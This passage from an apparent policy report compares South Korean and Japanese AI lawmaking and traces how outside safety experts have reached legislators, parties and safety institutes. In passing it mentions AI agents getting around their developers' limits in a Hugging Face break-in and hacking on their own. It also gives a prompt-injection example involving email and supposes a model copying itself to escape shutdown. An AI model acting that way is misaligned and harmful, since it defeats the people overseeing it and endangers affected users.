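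The bill on children builds on an amendment that was fully in force by 21 July. According to Shin & Kim, the Act now guarantees a part in policymaking to people who have difficulty using AI. The Act has no comparable clause for people who study severe risks.

None of the reported explanations for the nine bills cites an outside expert. The sponsors' offices may well have consulted some, and the full explanatory notes might name them. But on the available evidence, no bill meets the first condition for influence, which is a documented request from an expert.

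### Kim Sung-won's bill on high-risk models

Kim Sung-won's bill is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It would give the state a legal basis to designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. In the bill's stated reasons, its ten sponsors argued that powerful new models were making such threats real. They said the current law had only general rules on high-impact AI and no adequate system for managing high-risk models or responding to cyber threats.

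That description leaves out the safety duty in Article 32. The sponsors may have overlooked it or thought it too weak to count. The omission makes little practical difference, because the government believed in January that the duty covered no existing model.

Designation could cover dangerous models that fall below a computation threshold. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the South Korean threshold, and testers found that it could break into power companies' networks, Article 32 would not apply to the model. Under Kim's bill, the government could designate the model because of what it can do, however little computation its training took.

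It would also have the drawbacks of the capability test open to Japan: uncertainty for developers and a need for good evidence about each model. The reported summary mentions no role for AISI in supplying that evidence. It also omits the criteria for designation, the duties that would follow and the punishment for ignoring them, so it is hard to tell whether "manage" means an occasional report or a power to keep a model off the market.

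The bill's scope is also uncertain. Its general wording could cover a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since such a model clearly endangers public safety. But Kim's office described the bill as a way to defend against cyber threats and protect critical infrastructure. As in Japan, cyberattacks seem to have prompted the discussion of severe risks, and biological weapons and loss of control received less attention.

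The security events of 2026 are the most plausible reason for the bill, which Kim introduced after the release of Claude Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. The reported explanation mentions new high-performance models in general, but neither event. Safety researchers had been asking for years for rules based on models' abilities, but none of their published requests connects to the bill's text.

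Kim's party is now in opposition, so the bill needs support from the governing Democratic Party. The drafting group could also include the idea in the government's revision, since the group is examining the main issues in members' bills.

### Kim Hyun's bill on AI agents

Kim Hyun's bill, which has twelve sponsors, would require businesses to decide beforehand how far an AI agent's authority extends. They would also have to manage the security problems and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems.

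A travel company might let its agent read a customer's calendar and book a hotel below a fixed price, but not open the customer's work email. If a malicious web page contained instructions to forward that email, the agent would be unable to access it. Limiting access this way is ordinary computer security applied to a new kind of program, and it would prevent many everyday accidents.

It would also help somewhat with loss of control, because a system with few permissions can do less damage. However, the hardest cases involve agents that get around their developers' limits, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Requiring companies to set limits is useful only if somebody also tests whether the limits hold, and the reported summary does not mention independent testing.

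Kim Hyun introduced the bill on 25 June, so the July break-in cannot have prompted it. The bill may have helped put agents on the agenda of the drafting group, which took them up in September, but companies were launching such products quickly and the drafters would probably have noticed them anyway.

### Ethics principles without sanctions

On 24 August MSIT announced national ethics principles for AI. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, had worked on them since December 2025 with its own working group and advisers, separate from the groups revising the Act.

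The principles begin with three values: human dignity, the common good and the "sustainability of humanity". Seven principles sit under these values: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Lee Gyu-lee's Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reports that they are a common reference for developers, users, public agencies and civil society, with no penalty for ignoring them.

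The government explains "sustainability of humanity" as making sure AI benefits both present and future generations, though the phrase could be read as a reference to human extinction. The safety principle calls for risk management suited to a system's purpose. This standard is awkward for a general-purpose model, because the danger may come from a use its developer never intended.

Choi Kyung-jin of Gachon University, who in 2024 had asked for lighter data rules, described the principles as a declaration of values and wanted industries to write more specific codes. An unnamed industry official said that companies developing AI obviously had to do these things anyway, which would mean the safety principle adds nothing to what they must already do.

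The word "safety" therefore became more prominent in government policy without gaining legal force. MSIT plans to add examples and self-assessment checklists for organisations, which could make the principles more practical but would not make them binding.

Seungmin Helen Lee, whose field is cyber risk, had recommended the opposite approach in July. She wanted a phased timetable for enforcing the Act, with higher penalties, instead of a longer grace period. According to reports, none of the eight bills would raise the fines for the existing duties.

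### The National AI Strategy Committee

The National AI Strategy Committee has the most authority over the direction of the revision. President Lee Jae-myung had promised during the election campaign to lead AI policy himself, and a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 gave the committee its present form. According to Shin & Kim, the committee grew from 45 members to 50 and from one vice-chair to three, and the civilian vice-chair became a full-time post. The ministers for defence, health, the environment, labour and small businesses also joined.

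Its powers also grew, and it can now decide national AI strategy, coordinate policies across ministries, and check whether ministries have carried out its plans. It cannot pass laws, but a ministry that wants to introduce one has good reason to follow its advice.

The committee has eight subcommittees and set up six task forces. According to the government's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), these and other groups held around 100 meetings in three months, and a two-day debate, to produce the plan's first draft in November 2025. The plan has twelve strategy areas, including data centres, talent, models, regulatory reform, culture, defence and an "AI Basic Society", but none is named for safety.

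Civil society's clearest route into the committee is the social subcommittee under Yoo Jae-yeon. In early 2026 it met People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Digital Justice Network and others to discuss the plan. According to Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society*, participants warned that unequal access to AI could widen gaps in knowledge and income. The reported discussion did not cover weapons or loss of control, which is unsurprising given the meeting's subject.

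The available accounts do not identify any civilian member as a specialist in catastrophic risk. Such a specialist might sit on a subcommittee or task force, whose members are harder to trace. Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair, was previously the president's senior secretary for AI. When Ha returned to AI policy in this role, Ha promised to prove the committee's worth through results, according to Park Jong-jin's ETNews column (2026).

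### The decision of 6 November

According to Park Jong-jin's *'AI Legislative Framework' Puts the Basic Act First* (2026), Ha chaired the committee's third plenary meeting on 6 November, where about 60 civilian members, ministers and agency heads adopted a framework for all future AI legislation.

The committee was responding to a flood of bills. Between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, members and the government had proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. Kim Dong-won's ZDNet Korea article *AI Legislation to Amend Existing Laws First* (2026) sets out the committee's main rules:

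- Ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or their decrees before proposing a new law.
- Defence and national security, which the Act exempts, should have separate legislation.
- AI data centres and similar fields may also get their own laws if industry needs them quickly.
- For companies, the government should clarify existing rules and avoid adding duties.
- If misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle, the government should legislate quickly.

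The defence rule turns the science minister's December 2024 suggestion of a later defence law into official policy. A defence AI law might satisfy the rights groups if it restricts autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it could instead mainly help the armed forces buy AI. The action plan's goal of making South Korea a strong "AI-based" defence power suggests that helping the armed forces buy AI will at least be a prominent aim.

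The last two rules matter more for catastrophic risk. Kim Sung-won's bill has the right form because it amends the existing Act, but it would probably add duties for some developers. Its supporters could appeal to the rule on urgent legislation, but that rule concerns misuse and applies once a danger has become real. It therefore fits a wave of AI cyberattacks better than a model that might escape human control next year.

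The preference for clarifying rules resembles what the Federation of Korean Industries had requested eight days earlier, but that request is unlikely to have been the source. The committee's count of bills stopped on 19 October, so its staff were probably preparing the framework before the federation published its list. MSIT had also been promising minimal regulation since 2025.

The committee also created seven task forces, including one on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This group reports directly to Ha and has until June 2027 to find ten tasks to add to the action plan. Another, on cyber resilience, has until March to produce a system for checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres.

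A superintelligence task force is a notable step for a government whose 2024 summary of the AI Basic Act did not mention the largest models. But "responding" to superintelligence could mean preventing a disaster, preparing the economy or making sure South Korea builds such a system too. The other task forces, on subjects such as training data, Korean chips and opportunities for young people, are mostly about growth. The committee planned to finalize the members and start work by the end of November. If safety researchers are among the members, the ten tasks would be a specific place to look for their influence.

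### Two proposals for laws outside the Act

The rule against unnecessary new laws soon faced a test, because two separate laws on AI were already in preparation.

Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues introduced an "AI Basic Society" bill on 2 September. It would give everyone the right to use basic AI services, to have AI decisions explained and reviewed, and to seek redress. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and issue corrective orders. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill is meant to complement the AI Basic Act. The bill contains much of what the rights groups failed to get in 2024, although ZDNet Korea's report does not credit them. There is no sign that the Assembly had voted on it by early December.

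The other proposed law comes from the media and communications regulator and is meant to protect people who use AI services. The regulator announced the plan in September and had been consulting a study group of technology, industry and legal experts since 2024. iNews24 reported that the group's leader, Gachon University law professor Kwon Eun-jung, presented an outline at a forum on 30 November. The proposal had not yet reached the Assembly as a bill.

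Its section on agents is stricter than Kim Hyun's bill as reported. An agent would have to stay within the authority its user gave it, ask before important actions, keep records and have an immediate stop function. If it acted without asking and caused harm, the law would presume the company was at fault. Companies that broke certain rules could face fines linked to their revenue, and some serious violations would be crimes.

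The stop function resembles the emergency stop that Cho In-cheol proposed in 2024, which the Assembly left out of the AI Basic Act, but its purpose is narrower. A customer could use it to stop an agent from making an unwanted purchase, though it would not necessarily let a government shut down a model that had copied itself to other computers.

At the forum, the prosecutor Shin Hye-jin came closest to discussing severe harm. After speakers mentioned cases of AI agents hacking on their own, Shin called for defined duties of care for AI designers and a legal duty to keep technical documents and logs. Shin expected negotiations between ministries to take years and said even 2027 would be too late. Industry speakers worried about duplicate regulation, and a lawyer for the AI company Wrtn Technologies wanted to try voluntary rules first. Kwon argued that a single law would prevent overlap, but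 the Strategy Committee had just told ministries to look for solutions in existing laws.

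## Informal routes through parties, safety institutes and international networks

People outside government can also reach policymakers by speaking to a party committee, working with a state safety institute or meeting officials at an international summit. These contacts are harder to trace than panels, hearings and consultations, which leave at least a partial public record. In Japan, the route through the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has repeatedly led to government action. The party heard from an internationally known researcher on catastrophic risk in March 2024.

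### The LDP's own hearings

In February 2023 the LDP set up a project team on AI under the legislator Masaaki Taira, who later became digital minister. The team held seven meetings with invited speakers in seven weeks, and by 30 March it had a draft of its first AI White Paper. Four lawyers and a McKinsey consultant helped to write it. The speakers included Yutaka Matsuo, who now chairs the government's AI strategy expert panel, and two of its current members, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Ren Ito, then at Stability AI. The speaker closest to safety research was Kojin Oshiba of Robust Intelligence, which tested AI systems for weaknesses.

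The LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024) lists 33 more meetings that the team held between April 2023 and March 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI came first, followed by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google, Meta, and several banks and city governments. On 7 March 2024, Matsuo and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal spoke about government policy for advanced AI systems.

Bengio helped invent modern machine learning and has become prominent for warning that people could lose control of AI. He worked for a university, so he counts as a nongovernmental safety expert. No other recorded meeting in either country gave such an expert such direct access to the politicians preparing an AI law.

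The party's position on severe risk changed around that time. Its 2023 draft had grouped the risks under human rights, national security and democracy, and did not mention losing control of AI. In its April 2024 paper, five weeks after Bengio's visit, the party wrote that people might one day be unable to control AGI, with destructive results, and that experts around the world were already warning about this. It also asked the government for a minimal legal framework for AI models that pose extremely large risks.

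Bengio may have contributed to the passage on AGI. But the party published only the title of his session, so nobody can compare his requests with the paper, and many researchers had given the same warning publicly in 2023. The proposal for a law more clearly came from members of the team's working group, who had presented a draft law on 16 February, three weeks before he spoke.

### From a party draft to a government bill

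The law professor Naoto Ikegai and four practising lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, wrote that draft. The law firm Atsumi & Sakai, in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), called it a private proposal aimed at particularly powerful generative AI. The party intended to press for a law within 2024, with penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024*.

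The seven proposed duties were based on promises that American AI companies had already made to the White House. Developers would have to test high-risk AI themselves and through outsiders, share information about risks with the government, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and encourage third parties to find and report flaws. They would also have to tell users about AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, and support research on social risks.

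| | Party draft, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Bill outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose | All businesses, in general terms | Providers of highly capable AI with some use in Japan |
| Safety measures | Seven duties, including outside testing | None specified | Required, but not yet specified |
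| Reports | Regular reports to the state or a third party such as AISI | None required | Reports of serious harm, and answers to official requests |
| Penalties | For breaking duties or orders | None | For failing to respond to the government |

The government soon considered the party's request. Within weeks of the white paper, the Cabinet Office had written a discussion paper with a section on developers of high-risk AI, and in July 2024 the government created the study group that recommended the AI Promotion Act.

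The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) says that the lawyers' draft "became the foundation of the AI Act". This is an exaggeration. The draft and the Act share the aim of promoting AI while limiting its risks, but the Act contains none of the draft's special rules for frontier developers. The outline of November 2026 is much closer to the draft.

The 2024 paper warned that if an American company's model caused trouble, the company would first give details to the American and European authorities, which had legal powers, and Japan would learn less, and later. In May 2026 the party repeated that Japan must not be at such a disadvantage in an emergency. It asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that act in bad faith and ignore requests under Article 16, the Act's investigation clause. Six months later, the outline proposed penalties for companies that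 fail to respond to the government.

Ikegai, Tonomura and Okada were in the party's working group when it made this request, and all three joined the government's working group that autumn. The steps from request to text are better documented here than anywhere else in the Japanese process. But officials had their own reason to want penalties, since some companies had refused to cooperate with them, and the release of Claude Mythos had made the subject urgent. The three men are also specialists in technology law, so their success is evidence that outside lawyers can use the party route, and it gives safety researchers some reason to try it.

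The party also claims credit for Japan's AISI, which it had requested in an urgent proposal in December 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Response to the Proposals of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee* instead traces the institute to an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida that month. The two accounts are compatible, but Japan had reason to want an institute even without the party's proposal, since Britain and the United States had announced theirs only a month earlier.

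Two years later, the party and the government both moved to expand AISI. On 26 November 2025, AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, and Cabinet Office officials spoke to the party's AI subcommittee about strengthening the institute. The subcommittee discussed a draft proposal on 17 December and issued it on 19 December, asking for an increase from about 30 staff to 60 as a first step. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers the same day to aim for 200, so the two sides had probably coordinated beforehand. The proposal itself refers to a supplementary budget that gave the Cabinet Office 8.8 billion yen to strengthen AISI.

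### The nearest South Korean equivalent

South Korean accounts of the AI Basic Act do not describe a party committee that holds regular hearings and publishes a list of its speakers. Outsiders seem to depend more on individual legislators. In the best-documented example, Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced a petition that put the rights groups' draft law before the Assembly, but this came a week too late for the science committee's vote.

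Members of the Assembly also host policy forums with outside speakers. There is no record of a catastrophic-risk researcher using one to ask for a change to the Act, but there are many forums, and newspapers are unlikely to report the small ones.

The party route is also less dependable in South Korea because the governing party changes more often. The People Power Party governed in 2024 but was in opposition by 2026, so a researcher who had spent two years getting to know its AI specialists would have had to start again with the Democrats. In Japan, Taira's circle kept its access under three prime ministers, all from the LDP.

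### Access through the safety institutes

Japan's state safety institute, AISI, deals mostly with other public bodies, though a researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model might think of going there first. In slides from October 2025, the economy ministry listed AISI's related organisations as ten ministries and agencies and five public research institutes, including the communications institute NICT and the science institute RIKEN. AISI has partnership agreements with such research institutes and uses their results. Some of its 31 staff also hold posts at RIKEN or at the agency that houses AISI.

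Companies can also work with the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) in two ways. In a working group run by the institute, specialists in particular fields, mainly from private companies, try out safety evaluations and write guides. AI developers can also sign agreements with the institute. Under an October 2025 memorandum, Anthropic and AISI share information on evaluating models, develop testing tools and exchange views on where the technology is going.

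Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi on 29 October, the day of the signing, with the minister for AI and Murakami also present. He addressed the LDP's subcommittee the same day. There is no record of a safety nonprofit in either country getting similar access in a single day. The head of a large AI company brings investment as well as expertise, and Takaichi told Amodei that she hoped for more investment in Japan.

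Outside researchers who contribute through AISI may be hard to identify afterwards. According to the Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. AISI did the same with an automatic testing tool it had commissioned from NEC and others. This is normal practice for a public agency, but if either product influenced a rule, observers would see only AISI's name.

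There is no documented case of an outside researcher's finding reaching the law through Japan's AISI. The Cabinet Office wrote in its assessment of the institute that AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself and had produced only guides for companies. AISI was also not checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. It therefore had few test results of its own when the Diet debated the AI Promotion Act in 2025, though Murakami could still speak for it on the government's panels.

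This route could open to more researchers as AISI grows. The LDP wants every ministry to send staff to the institute, and wants to let AISI pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. An independent evaluator could then take a job there and examine models that outsiders never see, but would give up some freedom to criticise the government publicly and would no longer count as a nongovernmental expert.

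South Korea's AISI opened on 27 November 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, in partnership with a consortium of companies, universities and research bodies. The Assembly's science committee had approved the AI Basic Act the day before, so the institute's findings cannot have shaped the Act's duties. They could have informed the enforcement decree a year later, but no finding from the institute or its consortium appears in accounts of that decree. MSIT's drafting team is anonymous, so a consortium member may have been on it.

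The two institutes also exchange information abroad. Japan's institute leads work on joint testing in an international network of safety institutes, and the United States has signed agreements with both countries to develop industry standards. An independent researcher can join these intergovernmental arrangements only if one of the institutes brings her in.

### Summits, the Hiroshima Process and the international report

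Three international efforts have given researchers some access to both governments.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies back it, and its co-lead author Stephen Clare has compared its purpose to that of the UN's climate science panel, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026). Governments nominate advisers to the report. The January 2025 edition lists Kitano for Japan and Kyoung Mu Lee, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, for South Korea.

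Kitano is well placed to bring the report's findings to the Japanese government because he sits on its AI strategy expert panel. In June 2026, however, the risk he discussed there was losing access to foreign models. The record does not link any passage in either country's official texts to a nominee. The report also summarises evidence without recommending particular laws, so its influence might be hard to trace even if an official relied on it heavily.

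South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, with the leaders meeting online and the ministers in person. President Yoon Suk Yeol said at the summit that his country would seek to create an AI safety institute, and the Act passed that December gave the institute a legal basis. Japan had announced its own institute soon after the earlier British summit. The summits probably did more than any single expert to give the two countries their institutes. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk had helped put the subject on the summits' agenda, but the pressure in Seoul and Tokyo to create institutes came from other governments.

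Japan wants to host a summit in 2028 or later. The Cabinet Office's preliminary list of matters to settle includes which countries and international organisations to invite, and how many Japanese and foreign companies. It has no entry for researchers or civil society, though officials expect to revise it.

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) reports that 58 countries and regions had joined the supporters' group for the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary G7 principles, by October 2025. Developers of advanced AI can answer a questionnaire about how they follow the principles, and the OECD publishes the answers. By March 2026, 25 organisations had answered it, including nine Japanese companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

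Safety researchers can use these answers to show officials what a company has promised. But companies describe their own practices and choose whether to take part, so the answers are poor evidence about the developers that cause the most concern.

Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, also suggests reviving an older Japanese principle, controllability, as AI becomes more autonomous. It was one of eight principles for AI development that Takaichi proposed to the G7 in 2016, when she was communications minister. The ministry's 2017 guidelines asked developers to pay attention to whether people could control their systems. Yoshinaga's article could have influenced the duties on AI that behaves in unexpected ways, which the government drafted a year later, but officials did not need an outsider to suggest the idea. Takaichi had promoted it nine years before the article appeared,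 and she was prime minister when they wrote the outline.

Foreign nonprofits have also had some contact with Japanese politicians. The Boston Global Forum, an American organisation, invited Taira to give a keynote speech at its 2026 conference in Tokyo. He argued there for global AI rules that include China, as the forum reported in *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026). The event shows that the two know each other, but because Taira was the speaker, it gives little evidence of what advice he received. There is no similar record of a foreign safety nonprofit briefing South Korean officials on the AI Basic Act.

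### Recorded contacts of safety nonprofits

Japan's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a nonprofit that promotes research on keeping AI in line with human intentions. According to membership lists, its representative director, Koichi Takahashi, belonged to two advisory bodies of the communications ministry in late 2024, a 36-member conference on AI and society and its study group on AI governance. Hiroshi Yamakawa, head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with brain-like AGI, was also a member of the conference.

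Takahashi's seats are the strongest evidence of access for a Japanese safety nonprofit. The conference had written two of the three sets of guidelines that the government merged into its AI business guidelines in 2024, so its members were close to the drafting of these voluntary rules. Neither body drafted the AI Promotion Act. The ministry listed Takahashi's posts at RIKEN and Keio University before the one at ALIGN, so it may have wanted him mainly as a scientist. The lists do not record what he said.

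He probably spoke to the LDP as well. On 16 April 2026, a Professor Koichi Takahashi from the same Keio graduate school addressed the party's subcommittee at a session on data centres. The party gave only his university post, so its list of 26 meetings does not mention ALIGN, although the organisation's head may have spoken at one of them. The session's topic was not closely related to alignment, and it is unclear whether he raised the subject.

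There is no public record of AI Safety Tokyo, a local group for people interested in AI safety, meeting Japanese legislators or officials about Japan's AI law. There is also no public record of South Korean groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk meeting legislators or officials there about the AI Basic Act.

The missing records are weak evidence that they had no contact. Neither government publishes a complete diary of its officials' meetings, and a small group has little reason to announce an informal conversation with a legislator's aide and may have promised to keep it private. Members can also take part under the name of a university or employer, as Takahashi probably did. The missing records are better evidence against regular and prominent access, because a group that met ministers every month would probably mention it when asking for donations.

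### What informal access gains and costs

The clearest advantage of the party route is its speed. In 2023, an LDP project team started from nothing and drafted a national strategy in eight weeks. In 2025, 23 days after Murakami gave a talk on strengthening AISI, the prime minister ordered it. Someone who speaks to a party committee at the right moment can affect a decision before the government has committed to a draft, whereas officials have usually settled the main points by the time a public consultation opens.

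Trust builds when politicians hear from the same person several times. Matsuo spoke to the LDP's team in February and November 2023, March 2024 and February 2026. Bengio appeared beside him at the March 2024 session and, as a foreign scientist with no vote or business in Japan, may well have benefited from appearing with someone the legislators already knew. Politicians can also ask basic questions in private that they would avoid at a televised hearing.

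The same familiarity also limits who gets invited. Matsuo, Ikegai, Okada, Tonomura, Kitano and Ito appear repeatedly in the party's lists and on the government's panels. If none of them considers biological weapons a priority, a specialist on the subject may never get an invitation, and no rule entitles her to one. The party listed 26 meetings between October 2025 and April 2026. Several featured AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Sakana AI, but none of the 26 had a speaker whom the party identified with a safety nonprofit.

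The public record also depends on a few people. The LDP deserves credit for publishing the names of its speakers, which MSIT did not do for the team that drafted its decree. But the lists don't include minutes. Many of the party's AI documents are on Taira's personal website, including the 2023 draft, which is still marked "strictly confidential". If he took the site down, much of the evidence about this route would be harder to find.

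Researchers can make their informal advice easier to trace by publishing dated recommendations. If Bengio had published a page of recommendations on 7 March 2024, anyone could now compare it with the party's white paper of 11 April and the laws that followed.
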